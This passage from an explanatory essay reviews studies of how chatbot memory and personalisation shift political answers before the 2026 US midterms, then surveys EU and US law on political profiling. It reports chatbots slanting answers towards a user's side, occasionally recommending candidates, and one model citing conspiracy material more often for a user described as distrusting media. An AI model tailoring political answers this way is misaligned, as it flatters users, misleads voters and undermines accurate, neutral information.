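Before the 2026 midterm elections, critics also complained about chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Reports like this show that these problems exist, but measuring how often they occur requires asking many users' chatbots the same questions.

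### ChatGPT with and without memory

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit of ChatGPT with 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last days before the midterms. Participants installed a browser extension that put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory feature on, so that answers could draw on the user's earlier conversations, and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

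Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told which answers used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the researchers asked everything twice. They could then compare the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers under the same setting.

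With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side. The researchers equate 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, so this shift is about 0.08 points. That is small, but a few large changes could produce the same average. For example, if one answer in 36 moved by three points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would also be about 0.08 points.

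A shift towards the user's side can make an answer more or less neutral, at least as the judges scored it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so the answer became more balanced as it moved towards the user's side.

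The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for, and both used memory. This doesn't contradict McQue, since the problem may be real but rare, and other chatbots may behave differently. The answers seemed to differ in slant because they emphasised different things. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, as Tameez (2026) notes in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a summary for the journalism site Nieman Lab.

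These results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The participants agreed to install an extension that sent questions through their accounts, so they may not be typical users. AI judges may also share blind spots about slant. The audit could understate the total effect of personalisation, because the model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

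### Why this is closer to statistical discrimination

In the Princeton audit, people who asked the same question got systematically different answers depending on which side they were on, much as applicants with equal test scores are treated differently in the economic models. A chatbot that gives everyone the same survey figure about Republicans does not treat its users differently in this way.

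As in those models, atypical members of a group would be worse served. If ChatGPT guesses that a user is a Republican and emphasises what most Republicans care about, a Republican who wanted to understand the Democratic candidate gets a worse answer and has no way to notice. Unlike a rejected applicant, this user may even be pleased with the result.

But the audit doesn't show that ChatGPT guessed anyone's party. Several processes could produce the same shift:

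| What ChatGPT might do | Example | Statistical discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the user's party and apply a belief about that party | Stress border security because the user seems to be a Republican | Yes |
| Use an interest the user has mentioned | Stress drug prices because the user has asked about insulin | No |
| Agree with an opinion the user has expressed | Praise a tariff that the user has praised | No |
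| Copy the user's vocabulary | Write "pro-life" because the user does | No |

The researchers switched memory on and off as a whole without varying its contents, so they can't separate these. The distinction matters for fairness because a user's question about insulin prices is evidence of that person's interests, while inferring the same interest from the user's party is profiling.

An older, smaller study contains clearer signs of inference. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) put either conservative or liberal statements about guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes in the custom instructions of ChatGPT accounts, without naming a party, and then asked for three ways to improve America. Given the conservative statements, ChatGPT recommended finishing border barriers and enforcing immigration laws. Given the liberal ones, it recommended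 automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy. None of the statements mentioned immigration, voting or energy, so ChatGPT appears to have inferred a political type from the four opinions, and then other opinions from that type.

The researchers used only three accounts and asked most questions once in each condition, so some of the differences could be chance. They also used an older model, GPT-4o. The effect depended on the question. Answers about how climate change affects the world were nearly the same for everyone, and the choice of news stories showed no relationship to politics.

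Hagar (2026) tested the mechanism more carefully in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. He gave six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic one sentence of memory about the user, then asked them five questions about the midterms. Every model could choose from the same ten articles for each question, so any change in the sources it cited came from the memory or from chance. The experiment had 3,000 trials.

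Telling a model that the user identified as a Republican moved its first three citations to the right. The shift was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. Telling it that the user identified as a Democrat had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. All six models already favored left-leaning sources, which may have limited any further shift in that direction. This lean also meant that the Republican label often made the sources more balanced, as with the answer in Ohio.

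Hagar also tested whether models infer politics from a job. American professors are mostly Democrats and estate agents are unusually likely to be Republicans, but telling a model that the user had either job produced no significant change. The estimated effect for estate agents was slightly leftward. The models responded to a stated party, but the test didn't detect them inferring one from an occupation. This doesn't rule out such inferences in everyday use, because real chatbot memories contain many more clues than one sentence and Hagar used his own software instead of ChatGPT.

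A stated preference for a particular publisher mattered much more than party, raising the chance of that publisher appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. Most people would probably accept this because the user expressed the preference themselves. A more worrying effect came from a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity. With that memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited one. A citation isn't an endorsement, but here personalisation could make an answer less accurate as well as less neutral.

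### European law on political opinions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as a special category of personal data, alongside health and religion. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the opinion public. The regulation covers only information about identifiable people, so a chatbot can report the share of a party's voters who want more public services, but storing a note that a particular user supports that party requires a legal justification.

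In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal the person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a company probably can't avoid the rule by storing a user's opinions on guns and abortion without naming a party.

A lawsuit against Austria's postal service is the closest legal counterpart to the economic theory. Österreichische Post used social and demographic data to estimate which party's advertising would interest people. Without one man's consent, it attributed to him a strong affinity with a party. He found this insulting and sued for €1,000. His objection did not depend on whether the company's averages were accurate. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that people can get compensation for a breach of the data protection rules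 only if they show actual damage, though the damage doesn't need to be serious.

The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant because software inferred the applicant's party would probably count as such a decision, but a shift of 0.08 points in an answer about tariffs almost certainly would not.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers who target political messages online may use only personal data that they collected from the person, with explicit consent for that purpose. They may not profile people using special categories of data such as political opinions, even with consent. An ordinary answer from ChatGPT is probably not political advertising, because no party has paid for it or published it. If a party ran its own chatbot and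 had it guess visitors' politics to adjust a campaign message, the ban on profiling would be much more likely to apply.

### American law on political affiliation

The United States has no general federal law against inferring someone's politics. Parties and campaigns routinely buy data and build models of individual voters, and many states record party registration in their voter files. California residents can ask businesses for the inferences those businesses hold about them, but the state's list of sensitive information, which includes religious and philosophical beliefs, does not specifically name political opinions.

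People have more protection against decisions based on party when the government makes those decisions. Since *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment generally prevents public employers from dismissing people for their party affiliation. The main exception is for jobs that reasonably require party loyalty, such as senior political adviser. Federal law also forbids agencies to discriminate by political affiliation in most personnel decisions.

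Private employers have more freedom, because the main federal law against job discrimination covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but not politics. Some state and city laws do cover politics. The District of Columbia bans discrimination by political affiliation in employment, housing and public accommodations, and California protects employees' political activities. So a private manager who used a chatbot's accurate figures about Democrats to reject a Democratic applicant could be breaking the law in Washington, D.C., but acting legally in a state without such a rule.
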